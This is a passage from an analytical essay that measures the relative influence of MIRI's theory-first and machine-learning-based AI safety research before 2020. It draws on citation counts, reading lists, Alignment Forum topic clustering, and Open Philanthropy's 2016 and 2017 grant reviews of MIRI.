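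| *Risks from Learned Optimization* | Mixed | June 2019 | 0.6 |

MIRI announced the paper *Corrigibility* in October 2014, and a workshop at a major AI conference accepted it for 2015. The paper is about how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, without giving the agent a reason to prevent or cause the press. None of its proposals fully solved the problem.

The last column matters when comparing counts. Fifty citations by the end of 2019 would be about ten a year for *Corrigibility* but twenty a year for the backflip paper. The paper on learned optimisation had less than seven months, and many papers take longer than that to get from submission to publication. Its count for 2019 would be almost useless as a measure of its influence, and later citations would fall outside the period.

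Riedel and Deibel's spreadsheet is a useful check on counts collected by hand. They had no dates for individual citations, but they collected their totals in 2020. Apart from collection errors, each total is therefore an upper limit on the paper's citations at the end of 2019.

One ranking also predates ChatGPT. Toner and Acharya used a map of science from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, in a version from before August 2021. The map groups papers by how they cite one another. In a group of 1,268 publications about AI risk and the future of AI, Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* was the most cited. *Concrete Problems* came second, ahead of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which had come out two years earlier. The exact order may not mean much, because citation databases tend to cover books less well than papers, but *Concrete Problems* was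 already among the most-cited works on AI risk before chatbots drove up citation counts.

Theory-first papers can rank highly if the category is narrow enough. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted the papers they studied into eight kinds of risk and listed two influential ones for each. For "undesirable behavior", the smallest category, they listed a paper on the corrigibility of rational agents and another on what happens when an agent can change its own code. Both are much closer to MIRI's interests than to deep learning.

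### The number of possible citers

A paper's citations come mainly from people who write about related subjects, and far more people wrote about machine learning than about agent foundations. The largest safety-related group on Toner and Acharya's map contained 4,406 papers, nearly all about adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model fail. If one in ten of those papers cited a particular article, it would have about 440 citations. Silva found 37 papers on agent foundations among 69,290 conference papers over six years, so *Logical Induction* would have received 37 citations from that group if every paper in it had cited it.

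Field normalisation is supposed to correct for this, but it needs a field large enough to have a meaningful average, and agent foundations was too small. Anyone normalising its papers has to use the average of a neighbouring subject, such as logic or AI, and the choice of subject can determine the result, as the invented example shows.

Correcting fully for field size would also be a mistake, because if ML-grounded researchers helped to create a large field, its size is partly evidence of their influence. The right correction depends on how much of the growth they caused.

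Toner and Acharya's figures suggest that much of the growth in robustness research had causes other than *Concrete Problems*. The robustness groups had almost no papers before 2014, grew slowly from about 2015 and took off around 2017. Their two most-cited papers, which introduced adversarial examples, came out in 2014 and 2015, before *Concrete Problems*. The surge came soon after *Concrete Problems*, but deep learning as a whole was also booming, and the dates alone can't show which was responsible.

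The case is weaker still for reward learning, the subject of the backflip paper. The three most-cited works in the area date from 2000, 2004 and 2009. Toner and Acharya thought much of the research had aims unrelated to AI safety, such as making robots respond better to individual users. A citation from one of these papers shows that someone used the cited work, but it rarely shows that a safety researcher changed what someone worked on.

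The safety-related groups together contained 15,197 papers, some of them irrelevant to safety. That is equivalent to less than 1% of the more than 1.9 million papers in groups made up mostly of AI research.

### What MIRI kept private

In *2018 update our new research directions*, Nate Soares (2018) explained MIRI's decision that November to keep most results private. He also described a new programme, run in parallel with agent foundations, that involved writing software to test the researchers' intuitions, much of it in the programming language Haskell. One aim was to find new foundations for optimisation that would be easier to understand and align than gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks. Soares wrote that MIRI would not release the technical details any time soon. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) describes the policy as covering its research overall, so it applied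 to more than the new programme.

A paper count would miss an unpublished result, even one that MIRI considered worth announcing. While working on the new programme, Soares had come across a solution to the original version of MIRI's "tiling agents" problem, the agent foundations question of how an agent can trust successors that it builds. He said a paper would be out soon, then added "Or, at least, eventually", because he wasn't spending much time writing papers.

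Riedel and Deibel found the effect in their data. Apart from some blog posts, the only MIRI papers they had for 2020 had first come out as preprints several years before. Taken literally, their paper count would suggest that MIRI stopped doing research around the time it employed more researchers than ever.

The policy most clearly distorts the number of papers for 2019. For that year, a comparison with CHAI or DeepMind reflects willingness to publish more than how much research each group did. The policy covered only the last 13 months before 2020, so it can't explain a low number of papers from 2016 or 2017. It probably had little effect on citations by the end of 2019 either, because papers from 2019 would hardly have had time to collect any.

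Outsiders can't tell how good the missing work was. Soares guessed that most people outside MIRI would regard it as "of academic interest but of no practical interest", so publishing it might not have brought many citations from machine learning researchers.

Secrecy makes citation counts a bad measure of MIRI's output, but it probably also reduced MIRI's influence on what other researchers worked on, because a result they can't read is unlikely to change their work. Some ideas could still have spread through conversations and workshops, and citation counts would miss that influence.

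Paper and citation counts are also a poor measure of some of MIRI's aims. Soares described its purpose as "deconfusion", which means making people able to think about a subject without talking nonsense. He listed the present-day understanding that AI accidents are an important risk as one of MIRI's contributions. If he was right, many researchers who never cited a MIRI paper had absorbed one of its main ideas. This is hard to test with citations because people rarely cite sources for what they consider common knowledge.

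### Who cites whom

A network analysis of which papers cite which can help show whether the two groups read each other's work. Citation totals don't show this, since two papers with 100 citations each could have entirely different readers.

Roytburg and Miller used this approach to study the division between AI safety and AI ethics, which deals more with present harms such as discrimination. They collected 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and used keywords to label each one as safety, ethics or a mixture. They then labeled each author based on their papers and linked authors who had written together. Their main measure was homophily, the share of links that join two authors with the same label, which came to 83.1%.

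High homophily can arise by chance, especially if one group is much larger than the other. Roytburg and Miller therefore shuffled the labels at random 1,000 times while keeping the links in place, and recalculated homophily each time. In a separate test they rewired the links but kept each author's number of links the same. Homophily in the real network was significantly higher than in either set of randomized networks. They also found that it took more steps through shared papers to connect authors in different communities than authors in the same one.

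They chose co-authorship over citations because citations are a noisy sign of what people have taken from a paper and run in only one direction. For machine-learning-based and theory-first research before 2020, the direction is useful because it can show that one group cites the other without being cited in return.

In another invented example, a set contains 75 ML-grounded papers and 25 theory-first ones. The ML-grounded papers make 200 references to other papers in the set, 20 of them to theory-first work. If the labels made no difference, about a quarter of the references, or 50, would go to theory-first work. The theory-first papers make 80 references, 32 of them to ML-grounded work, compared with about 60 expected by chance. Each group cites the other less than expected, but the ratio of actual to expected references is somewhat higher for the theory-first papers (0.53) than for the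 ML-grounded ones (0.40).

Shuffling the labels would then show whether a gap that large could be due to chance. The shuffling should stay within each publication year, because a paper can only cite earlier work. Otherwise, MIRI's early start would look like a difference in reading habits.

A single sentence can also distort the network. *Concrete Problems* cites five MIRI works in one sentence, which would add five links if every citation counted. Counting at most one link from each paper to each group reduces these to one.

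The small size of the early field is a harder problem. Roytburg and Miller dropped everyone with only one paper and still had 4,564 authors. When they removed the 400 best-connected people, homophily rose to 90.7%, which suggests that a minority of authors connected the two communities. Among a few dozen researchers, a single person could connect them. Paul Christiano worked at OpenAI, co-wrote *Concrete Problems* and contributed ideas to MIRI's machine learning agenda, so any analysis should be run with and without him.

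Toner and Acharya's map, which is a true citation network, put *Concrete Problems* in the group with Kurzweil and Bostrom, not in any of the eight groups on robustness, interpretability or reward learning. Only about 41% of the papers in its group were relevant to AI safety, and much of the work was philosophical. *Concrete Problems* was written for machine learning researchers, but its strongest citation links were apparently with the literature on AI risk. However, the map assigns each paper to only one group, even if several communities cite it, and an update in August 2021 redrew the groups. The placement therefore shouldn't carry much weight without a direct check of who cited the paper before 2020.

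### Conference papers since 2020

The balance in conference papers changed once language models became popular. Silva had a language model read the titles and abstracts of papers that ten major AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all papers. Over the same period, agent foundations fell from 17.6% of the safety papers to 0.6%.

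Agent foundations' share of safety papers fell because safety research as a whole grew 38-fold, while the number of agent foundations papers rose only from about six in 2020 to about eight in 2025. The conferences also grew, so agent foundations' share of all accepted papers fell by about half, from roughly 9 in 10,000 to 4 in 10,000.

The starting figure, the share for 2020, could have been 12% or 24% if the language model had misclassified just two papers. Silva marks any year with fewer than 50 safety papers as unstable for this reason. The sorting by topic was fairly reliable, with a kappa of 0.83 between the main model and a second one. The models agreed much less on whether safety was a central aim of a paper (kappa 0.46), so the total number of safety papers is also uncertain.

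Theory-first work's share of about a sixth in 2020 also can't be taken as its share of the field in the 2010s. Silva counted only papers in the conferences' main programmes, which excludes workshop papers such as *Corrigibility* and preprints such as *Logical Induction*. By 2020, MIRI had also been keeping most of its results private for more than a year. Counts of conference papers therefore understate theory-first research in both 2020 and 2025.

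Most of the growth was in work on trained systems. Over the six years, interpretability accounted for 761 papers, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) for 422 and alignment training for 398. Together they made up 72% of all the safety papers. These topics fit the ML-grounded agenda much better than MIRI's, but most of the papers appeared after ChatGPT's release had given researchers powerful new systems to study and commercial reasons to make them behave. Many of these researchers would probably have worked on language models whatever safety researchers had recommended in 2016.

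## Counting what newcomers were told to read and what the forums discussed

Citations come from people already writing papers, most of whom have chosen their subject. Reading lists reach people earlier, so they may come closer to measuring influence on what people choose to study. MIRI meant its list to steer that choice. In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares advised students who wanted to become MIRI researchers to learn some basic mathematics, pick one topic, read the papers on it and then solve an open problem.

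A reading list shows only what its compiler recommended. Nobody knows how many newcomers read the papers, and some chose a problem for other reasons. In *AI safety syllabus*, a guide for 80,000 Hours, Leike (2016) told undergraduates to write their thesis on something their supervisor found interesting. He advised PhD students to build up their expertise first and turn to AI safety in their last year or two.

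### Dating, coding and weighting a list

Compilers often revise a reading list without changing its date, so we first need to establish when each list took its present form. FLI's website gives February 2016 as the date of Krakovna's *Introductory Resources on AI Safety Research* (2016), but the list includes the backflip paper, which came out in June 2017. The version on Krakovna's blog (Krakovna, 2017) is dated 19 October 2017, so 2017 is the better year to use. CHAI's *Annotated Bibliography of Recommended Materials* has no date. Its newest entries, including *Logical Induction* from September, are from 2016, so CHAI probably last revised it around the end of that year.

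MIRI's guide is evidence of what MIRI recommended in about 2015. It stayed online long after that, but MIRI said in a March 2019 note that it had only lightly updated the guide since 2015. The guide leaves out MIRI's 2016 machine learning agenda, and its reading on logical uncertainty doesn't include *Logical Induction*. By 2019 MIRI was instead inviting programmers to workshops, telling them they didn't need to know its research first, and sending people who wanted the theory to "Embedded Agency", a newer introduction to agent foundations.

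Even early changes to a reading list can affect how it is coded. A reader commenting on *MIRI research guide* noticed that the new guide had no AI textbook and fewer computer science courses than the list it replaced. The later version has separate sections on AI and machine learning, but only archived copies would show when MIRI added them.

The standard readings have changed, so reading lists drawn up today can't replace those from before 2020. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), a study of how alignment researchers think about values, started from four "canonical" papers, each with more than 1,000 citations. All four are based on machine learning. The oldest is the backflip paper, and the other three, from 2021 and 2022, are about training language models.

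Each compiler should count once, so the annotated bibliography that MIRI also released in 2015 should not count as a separate list. *MIRI's technical agenda* presents it as further reading for people who had finished the agenda and its supporting papers.

The coding rule normally requires an author or funder to have connected the work to risks from advanced AI. For reading lists, the compiler makes that connection by including the work. Coders should also count textbooks separately from safety research, because introductory material could otherwise far outnumber the few papers that explain which problems a newcomer should work on.

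Weighting is meant to count the readings a compiler thought essential more heavily than those near the bottom of the page. The safest basis for weights is the compiler's own labels, such as CHAI's ratings from 1 (highest priority) to 5. If a list has no labels, an analyst might weight the first entry 1, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, but this works only if the order reflects importance.

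Weighting overviews by their position in a list can go badly wrong, as Krakovna's eight technical overviews show. They run from newest to oldest, and Soares and Fallenstein's agenda comes first because Krakovna dated it 2017, although MIRI had released it in December 2014. Weighted by position, theory-first overviews get 53% of the total and ML-grounded ones 26%. Under its original date, the agenda would have been sixth, and the shares would have been 23% and 46%.

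### Four lists from 2015 to 2017

Applying the coding rule to the four lists gives these tallies:

| Part of the list | Entries | ML-grounded | Mixed | Theory-first | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's guide: numbered readings | 31 | 0 | 2 | 29 | 0 |
| 80,000 Hours syllabus: research agendas | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CHAI's bibliography: technical entries rated 1 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Krakovna's list: technical overviews | 8 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
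| Krakovna's list: technical work | 18 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 1 |

MIRI's guide reflects its compiler most strongly. Its readings cover six topics, each of which starts with a paper by Soares or Fallenstein. Soares, Fallenstein or Yudkowsky is the first author of 13 of the 31 readings. This is expected in a guide for people who might join MIRI, but it means the guide shows what MIRI wanted newcomers to work on and reveals very little about what the rest of the field thought.

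The syllabus for 80,000 Hours leans heavily towards machine learning, except in its choice of research agendas, which looks balanced. Those agendas are *Concrete Problems*, Soares and Fallenstein's agenda, MIRI's machine learning agenda and a broad set of priorities from FLI. Leike told readers to do a PhD in machine learning, statistics or another subject related to AI. He put formal logic under "more remotely related" areas, whereas Soares opened his list of basics with set theory and logic. Leike also named 19 research groups where students could apply for internships or PhD places, including DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI. MIRI was not among them, although he did recommend local workshops in its MIRIx programme.

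CHAI's bibliography is the broadest of the four. In its sections on open technical problems, CHAI gave 53 entries one of the two highest ratings:

| CHAI's heading | Rated 1 | Rated 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 4 | 9 |
| Transparency | 2 | 8 |
| Foundational work | 1 | 8 |
| Preference inference | 2 | 6 |
| Reward engineering | 1 | 7 |
| Interactive AI | 1 | 2 |
| Corrigibility | 0 | 2 |

The heading closest to theory-first research, "Foundational work", has nine of the 53 entries, or 17%. Giving double weight to entries rated 1 lowers that share to 16%, so the choice of weights hardly matters. MIRI researchers wrote seven of the nine.

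Only one of the 11 technical entries that CHAI rated 1, the paper on the cooperative game, was by its own researchers. Paul Christiano had the most entries, with three of his own and *Concrete Problems*, which he co-wrote. His own three were blog posts about how to train or direct an AI system safely, so a count of formal papers would leave them out. They are coded as mixed because they propose ways of building learning systems but rest on argument. If all five mixed entries counted as theory-first, theory-first work would lead by six to five.

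The two parts of Krakovna's list together have seven ML-grounded and seven theory-first entries. Two of the theory-first entries are Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Steve Omohundro's paper on the drives that advanced AI systems would probably develop. Both make general arguments about agents, which count as theory-first under the rule, but another coder could put both works in "neither".

The balance also partly reflects Krakovna's decision to leave out "less neglected areas", such as safe exploration, distributional shift, adversarial examples and interpretability, and refer readers to *Concrete Problems* and CHAI for those. If CHAI's bibliography also dropped its robustness and transparency sections, it would have 30 highly rated entries left, and the share on foundational work would rise from 17% to 30%. Leaving out crowded topics therefore makes the field look more theoretical than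 it was.

People outside the field chose different readings. A spring 2018 course at Columbia University covered AI's effects on jobs, fairness, regulation and weapons as well as safety. Students spent four classes on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The class on "Concrete AI Safety" had two required readings, *Concrete Problems* and the paper on the cooperative game. None of MIRI's technical papers was on the syllabus. One course is weak evidence, but it suggests that Bostrom's book was better known outside the field than MIRI's mathematics.

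### How much the lists overlap

The Jaccard index measures how similar two lists are. It divides the number of works that appear on both lists by the number that appear on at least one:

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

An index of 1 means the lists are identical, and 0 means they share no entries. In the comparisons below, CHAI's list is the 67 entries CHAI rated 1 or 2 under its technical headings and "Broad Perspectives". Krakovna's list is the 26 technical entries, and MIRI's is the 31 numbered readings.

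| Lists compared | On both | On at least one | Jaccard index | Share of the shorter list on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krakovna and CHAI | 11 | 82 | 0.13 | 42% |
| MIRI and CHAI | 3 | 95 | 0.03 | 10% |
| MIRI and Krakovna | 1 | 56 | 0.02 | 4% |
| The four 80,000 Hours agendas and CHAI | 4 | 67 | 0.06 | 100% |

The index's main weakness is that it is low whenever one list is much longer than the other. In the last row, all four agendas that Leike recommended are on CHAI's much longer list, but the index is only 0.06. The table should therefore also give the share of the shorter list that appears on the longer one.

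The overlap is also lower because seven of Krakovna's entries are from 2017, too late for CHAI's bibliography. The bibliography includes 11 of the other 19 (58%).

MIRI's guide overlaps far less with the others. *Corrigibility* is the only numbered reading it shares with Krakovna's list, so two newcomers who started in 2017, one with each list, would have read almost entirely different papers. They would still have met a few of the same ideas, because MIRI's guide also recommends *Superintelligence* and the agent foundations agenda outside its numbered readings.

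Three works appear on all the other lists: *Concrete Problems*, the agent foundations agenda and MIRI's machine learning agenda. Someone using any of these lists in 2016 or 2017 would therefore have seen both groups' programmes.

That agreement is weaker evidence than three independent judgments would be, because the compilers knew one another's work. Krakovna helped with Leike's syllabus and sent readers to CHAI's bibliography. 80,000 Hours later told readers to use CHAI's bibliography instead of Leike's reading list. CHAI and Leike recommended the same chapters of several textbooks, and both misspelled David MacKay's surname as "McKay", so one probably copied from the other or both copied from an earlier list. However, the referrals are also a sign of uptake, because they sent more newcomers to CHAI's bibliography.

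Comparing reading lists by title can also hide a shared interest. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) compared research agendas by problem and summarised the agent foundations agenda under three headings: value specification, error tolerance and reliability. None of those names is among the eight problems they listed for DeepMind, so a Jaccard index based on names would be 0. Yet they found a DeepMind counterpart for all three. They treated reward gaming as part of value specification, connected error tolerance with whether people can safely interrupt an agent, and placed self-modification under reliability. They also wrote that several later agendas had tried to bring "lofty" problems down to machine learning. Two reading lists with no papers in common may therefore introduce newcomers to similar problems.

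### What the Alignment Forum discussed

Much of the field's discussion took place in blog posts, which reading lists only partly cover. The Alignment Forum, a curated website for alignment research, opened in 2018. For *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues collected 2,138 posts from the forum and 707 research preprints, then used a computer to sort them by subject.

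They first gave the title and abstract of each paper to SPECTER, a language model that turns a text into a list of 768 numbers. Papers about similar things get similar numbers. Many forum posts have no abstract, so for those they used the first two to five paragraphs. They then grouped the results with an algorithm called k-means. It starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each text to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its texts, and repeats until the groups settle. The aim is to make this total as small as possible:

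$$\sum_i \lVert x_i-\mu_{c(i)}\rVert^2$$

Here *xᵢ* is the position of text *i*, and *μ* is the centre of its group. More groups always allow a smaller total, so researchers usually stop when adding another group barely reduces it. Kirchner and colleagues chose five but acknowledged that the choice was partly subjective. They then named the groups by looking at who had written most in each one, and checked the names against the most common words.

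| Group | Subject | Items | Most prolific author | Top five authors' items, as a share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment foundations | Formal and conceptual foundations | 988 | Stuart Armstrong (154) | 45% |
| Value alignment | Working out and respecting human preferences | 670 | Stuart Armstrong (54) | 25% |
| Tool alignment | Systems that turn an input into an output, such as language models | 593 | Jacob Steinhardt (20) | 13% |
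| Agent alignment | Systems that act in an environment | 567 | Sergey Levine (55) | 29% |
| AI governance | Politics, economics and ethics | 383 | Daniel Kokotajlo (21) | 18% |

(The shares in the last column are upper limits, because an item by two of the top five authors counts twice.)

Alignment foundations is the largest group, with 31% of the 3,201 items, but the two machine learning groups, tool alignment and agent alignment, together have more, at 1,160. Which side is ahead depends on how the value alignment group is counted. It includes posts by Armstrong, Christiano and Rohin Shah, and much of it would probably be classed as mixed under the coding rule. If all of it counted as theory-first, that side would lead by 1,658 to 1,160.

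The five groups contain 356 more items than the 2,845 posts and papers analyzed, and Kirchner and colleagues don't explain why. They collected the forum posts twice, in March 2022 for the analysis and in June for the released dataset. Posts added between those dates are unlikely to account for the difference, because the field was producing only a little over 400 items a year on each platform. If all 356 extra items were in the foundations group, its true size would be 632, and value alignment would be the largest group. That is an extreme case, but the exact ranking is uncertain.

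Work in the foundations, value alignment and governance groups appeared mostly on the forum, while work in the two machine learning groups appeared mostly in papers. Counting papers alone would therefore miss a lot of theory-first work. The split may be partly due to the method, because abstracts and blog post openings differ in style, and SPECTER may have separated some texts by style when their subjects were similar.

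The choice of forum also favours theory-first work. According to Soares's guide, the Alignment Forum and LessWrong, an older discussion site, replaced the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum as MIRI's preferred places for public discussion. Machine learning researchers had conferences to write for. Kirchner and colleagues took most of their papers from Riedel and Deibel's database, which Steinhardt had criticised for missing machine learning work by independent researchers and students.

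To find missing papers, they trained a program to tell alignment papers from the other papers that alignment researchers cite, then ran it on preprints in the AI category. It picked out 4,621 more. The program made many mistakes, so many of these may not belong. But if all of them did belong and none was about foundations, alignment foundations' share would fall from 31% to 13%.

A post is also a smaller unit than a paper. Soares described the older forum as a place for researchers to discuss "unpolished partial results", and someone can write a post in an afternoon. Suppose, for simplicity, that everything in the foundations group was a post and everything in tool alignment was a paper. The break-even value would be

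$$\frac{593}{988}=0.60$$

so foundations would be ahead only if a post were worth more than 60% of a paper. Few people would value a typical post that highly, though some were more important than most papers.

A small circle of authors also wrote almost half of the nearly 1,000 posts and papers in the foundations group. Armstrong, who worked at FHI, wrote almost one in six. Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski of MIRI come next, with 95 and 94. In tool alignment the work was spread much more widely.

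The groups also overlap. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) reused them to categorize the field and gave one work on adversarial training as an example of both agent alignment and tool alignment.

The dataset's date range is its most serious limitation for measuring influence before 2020. The data run to 2022, and Kirchner and colleagues found fewer than 20 items a year before growth took off in 2017, so a large part of the total comes from 2020 or later. They did observe that the field began with foundations work, which fits MIRI's early start. Anyone who wants figures for the earlier period can download the dataset, drop everything after 2019 and run the grouping again.

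A review posted on the forum, covering public alignment work from 2019 and some from 2018, gives a rough check. The reviewer linked to more than 300 of about 500 candidate articles. Much of the review is about subjects that don't fit neatly into either group, such as learned optimisers, amplification and ways to stop an AI system from having too large an effect on the world. It discusses agent foundations much more briefly, with a short section on embedded agency and little more than a list of links on decision theory.

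The reviewer said the order of topics did not reflect their importance, so weighting them by position would be a mistake here too. The space given to each topic is a better guide, but an imperfect one, because the reviewer reported not following decision theory closely and skipped most work on interpretability and adversarial examples, as well as papers that mainly improved a score. The review therefore underrepresents both the most theoretical and the most practical work. It still gives some reason to doubt that theory-first writers dominated discussion in 2019 as much as their number of posts suggests.

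## Tracing influence through decisions and borrowed ideas

A paper can appear on every reading list without changing anyone's plans. To find out whether one group changed another's plans, an analyst can take a single decision, such as a grant, and work out what led to it. Political scientists call this process tracing. The analyst lists everyone who could have shaped the decision and how each might have done so, then considers what letters, dates and remarks to expect if each account were true. A document supports an account only if it is more likely under that account than under its rivals.

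Bayes' rule puts this into numbers. For two accounts, A and B, and a piece of evidence, E,

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(B\mid E)}=\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}\times\frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid B)}$$

Suppose a laboratory starts work on a problem three months after a nonprofit publishes an essay about it. The essay may have prompted the project, or the laboratory may have been going to start it anyway. In its paper, the laboratory thanks the essay's author. If laboratories do that 60% of the time when an essay prompted the work and 20% of the time when it didn't, the acknowledgment triples the odds that the essay prompted the project. An internal plan for the project dated before the essay would almost rule that out. The three-month gap is much weaker evidence because it fits both explanations.

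### Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI

Open Philanthropy's 2016 decision about how much to give MIRI is the best-documented decision of the period. It asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent results, and MIRI sent five. According to Open Philanthropy, four were about logical uncertainty. The other, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, used proof-checking software to study how a system can reason about computations like its own.

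Two of the four technical advisers (Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei) read each of the four papers. Open Philanthropy also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, reviewed the fifth result, logical induction, because MIRI had not yet written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda. The staff and advisers then met for a day to compare impressions.

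The sample included nothing on decision theory or corrigibility, though both were part of the agenda. It also leaned towards work by newer staff. Open Philanthropy had asked for this because it wanted to know what an extra researcher would add, and because Christiano might have collaborated on some of the older work.

The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". The paper by Fallenstein and Kumar was an exception, and Kosoy's unfinished draft on "optimal predictors" got very mixed reviews. Open Philanthropy summarized its advisers' view by saying the whole output was comparable to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It concluded that MIRI had made limited progress. It also concluded, though it called this view "particularly tentative", that agent foundations had little potential to reduce the risk compared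 with other research it might fund.

Open Philanthropy therefore decided against giving $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more full-time researchers. But it gave $500,000 for one year. It thought its assessment could be wrong, since MIRI had worked on the problem when few others did and hardly anyone was clearly qualified to judge the results. It also expected MIRI to bring in researchers who would not otherwise have worked at a leading laboratory, and it valued having some people who were unusually pessimistic about standard approaches. Part of the money was meant to thank MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review.

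The staff thought they could justify any figure from nothing to $1.5 million a year, and chose one that would signal their attitude to MIRI. The amount is therefore only a rough guide to their opinion of the research.

### Whose judgement counted

Outside experts could have prevented the larger grant by finding the mathematics weak, or the advisers could have done so by finding it irrelevant. The staff might also have made up their minds before the review began.

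*Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (Soares, 2016) reproduces an email that helps to separate these accounts. In it Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation, planned to ask the outside reviewers how novel and difficult the results were, and how much they improved the understanding of reasoning. He planned to ask only the four advisers whether such results would reduce AI risk. The outside reviews therefore support the judgement that progress was limited, but offer little evidence on whether MIRI had chosen the right problems. On that question, which matters most for agenda-setting influence, Open Philanthropy relied on its own staff and the four advisers, who had just published a different agenda.

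Open Philanthropy wrote that safety research seemed most promising when closely tied to cutting-edge AI research, and attributed that view mainly to its own and its advisers' intuitions. It also worried that Jessica Taylor was the only person at MIRI with much hands-on experience of machine learning. The evidence that ML-grounded researchers influenced the decision is therefore strong, although Open Philanthropy's staff may already have shared their view.

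The outside reviews are weaker evidence about MIRI's work than they seem, because Soares had predicted many of them. Before the reviews began, he gave Beckstead these probabilities for the outside reviewers' opinions:

| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 35% | 57% | 8% |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% | 35% | 25% |
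| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% | 65% | 10% |

Soares believed in the work and still gave an 80% chance that the outside reviewers would not call *Inductive Coherence* good, and a 92% chance for *Asymptotic Convergence*. Suppose a sceptic who thought both papers poor would have said 95% for each. When the reviews come back unenthusiastic, the odds move in the sceptic's favour by a factor of

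$$\frac{0.95}{0.80}\times\frac{0.95}{0.92}\approx 1.23$$

Someone who began undecided should now give the sceptic about a 55% chance of being right. The praise for *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Fallenstein and Kumar, would more than cancel out that shift towards the sceptic. Soares gave such praise a 10% chance, and if the sceptic had given it 5%, the praise would double the odds in MIRI's favour.

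This calculation is generous to MIRI. Soares said he hadn't thought hard about the numbers, and any organisation can protect itself by predicting that experts won't appreciate its work, although it then can't expect much credit for being misunderstood. Some of the criticism also surprised him. He had written that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone said the result in *Asymptotic Convergence* was wrong, apart from typos. One outside reviewer found several problems in the proofs and wrote that the results could not be established as they stood, but suspected that the proof was fixable. Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and Taylor published clarifications.

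The third account, that the staff had already decided, fits less well with what happened a year later, when new evidence led them to give much more.

### What MIRI disagreed with

Soares accepted much of the criticism. He agreed that neither *Inductive Coherence* nor *Asymptotic Convergence* was compelling on its own, and said they mattered because of how they fitted together. *Inductive Coherence* showed how to assign probabilities that respect known logical relationships. For example, if two claims can't both be true, their probabilities add up to no more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence* showed how to learn from patterns, such as how often each digit appears in π. The simplest ways of achieving these two properties turned out to be incompatible, and attempts to combine the properties led to logical induction.

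The deeper disagreement was about which problems to work on. One adviser's example of promising research was double Q-learning, a method that stops a common kind of learning system from overestimating how good its options are. Soares thought this was good work, but expected machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help. He attributed most of his disagreement with the advisers to two beliefs, neither of which a review of four papers could have settled. He was more pessimistic than they were about aligning a smarter-than-human system without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and more hopeful that basic research could change which kind of advanced AI came first.

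Dewey (2017), in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, set out the other side in more detail. "Highly reliable agent design" was MIRI's attempt to describe ideal reasoning and decision-making. Dewey had trouble getting a clear statement of the case for it, so he wrote his own. In his version, people may be unable to intervene once an advanced system becomes capable enough, and even minor design mistakes could then be catastrophic. Designers who have no satisfying account of how the system should reason will probably make many mistakes, so they should develop that account first.

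Soares called this a decent summary, but wanted more emphasis on small early choices that make a system hard to align later. He compared them to a choice made in the early 1970s by the designers of the programming language C, who marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. Programmers have dealt with the resulting security holes ever since.

Dewey agreed with much of this case but doubted that MIRI's research would produce an account that anyone could use. He knew of no complete set of axioms for an AI system that had helped anyone predict or fix a problem in a real one. His main example was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that no computer could run. Soares replied that AIXI mostly combined ideas the field already used. He thought the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes better showed what basic theory could do.

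Dewey also thought that if the work were very promising, more AI researchers would have become advocates for it. He doubted that poor communication explained their lack of interest, because the reviewers had generally described the papers accurately and some had praised the paper by Fallenstein and Kumar. But he gave a good counterexample himself when he noted that MIRI's decision theory had won few advocates among professional philosophers. He was fairly sure it was a significant advance in philosophy, mainly because a few philosophers who had studied it closely told him so, and he blamed social dynamics and poor communication for its lack of support. The same might be true of AI researchers, though Dewey had no similar group of experts vouching for the rest of MIRI's work.

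Because of these doubts, Dewey gave the research about a 20% chance of significantly helping people to build aligned systems, if it matured and little other alignment work existed. He halved this to 10% because another approach, training systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of, looked more promising. His view of that approach drew heavily on Christiano's writing. Christiano, an ML-grounded researcher, had therefore influenced both the advisers' verdict and the comparison that Dewey used to explain his own.

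One commenter objected that Christiano's approach might look better only because fewer people had tried to find fault with it. Christiano replied that it was also more concrete, and so easier to criticise. Dewey still wanted to fund some of MIRI's theoretical work, partly because other funders would probably neglect it. He thought MIRI was about the right size and was ambivalent about paying for it to grow.

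### The larger grant in 2017

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years. It attributed the increase largely to a very positive review of logical induction by one unnamed researcher, who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning. Until then, Open Philanthropy had found nobody with comparable credentials who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in the field, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement of MIRI.

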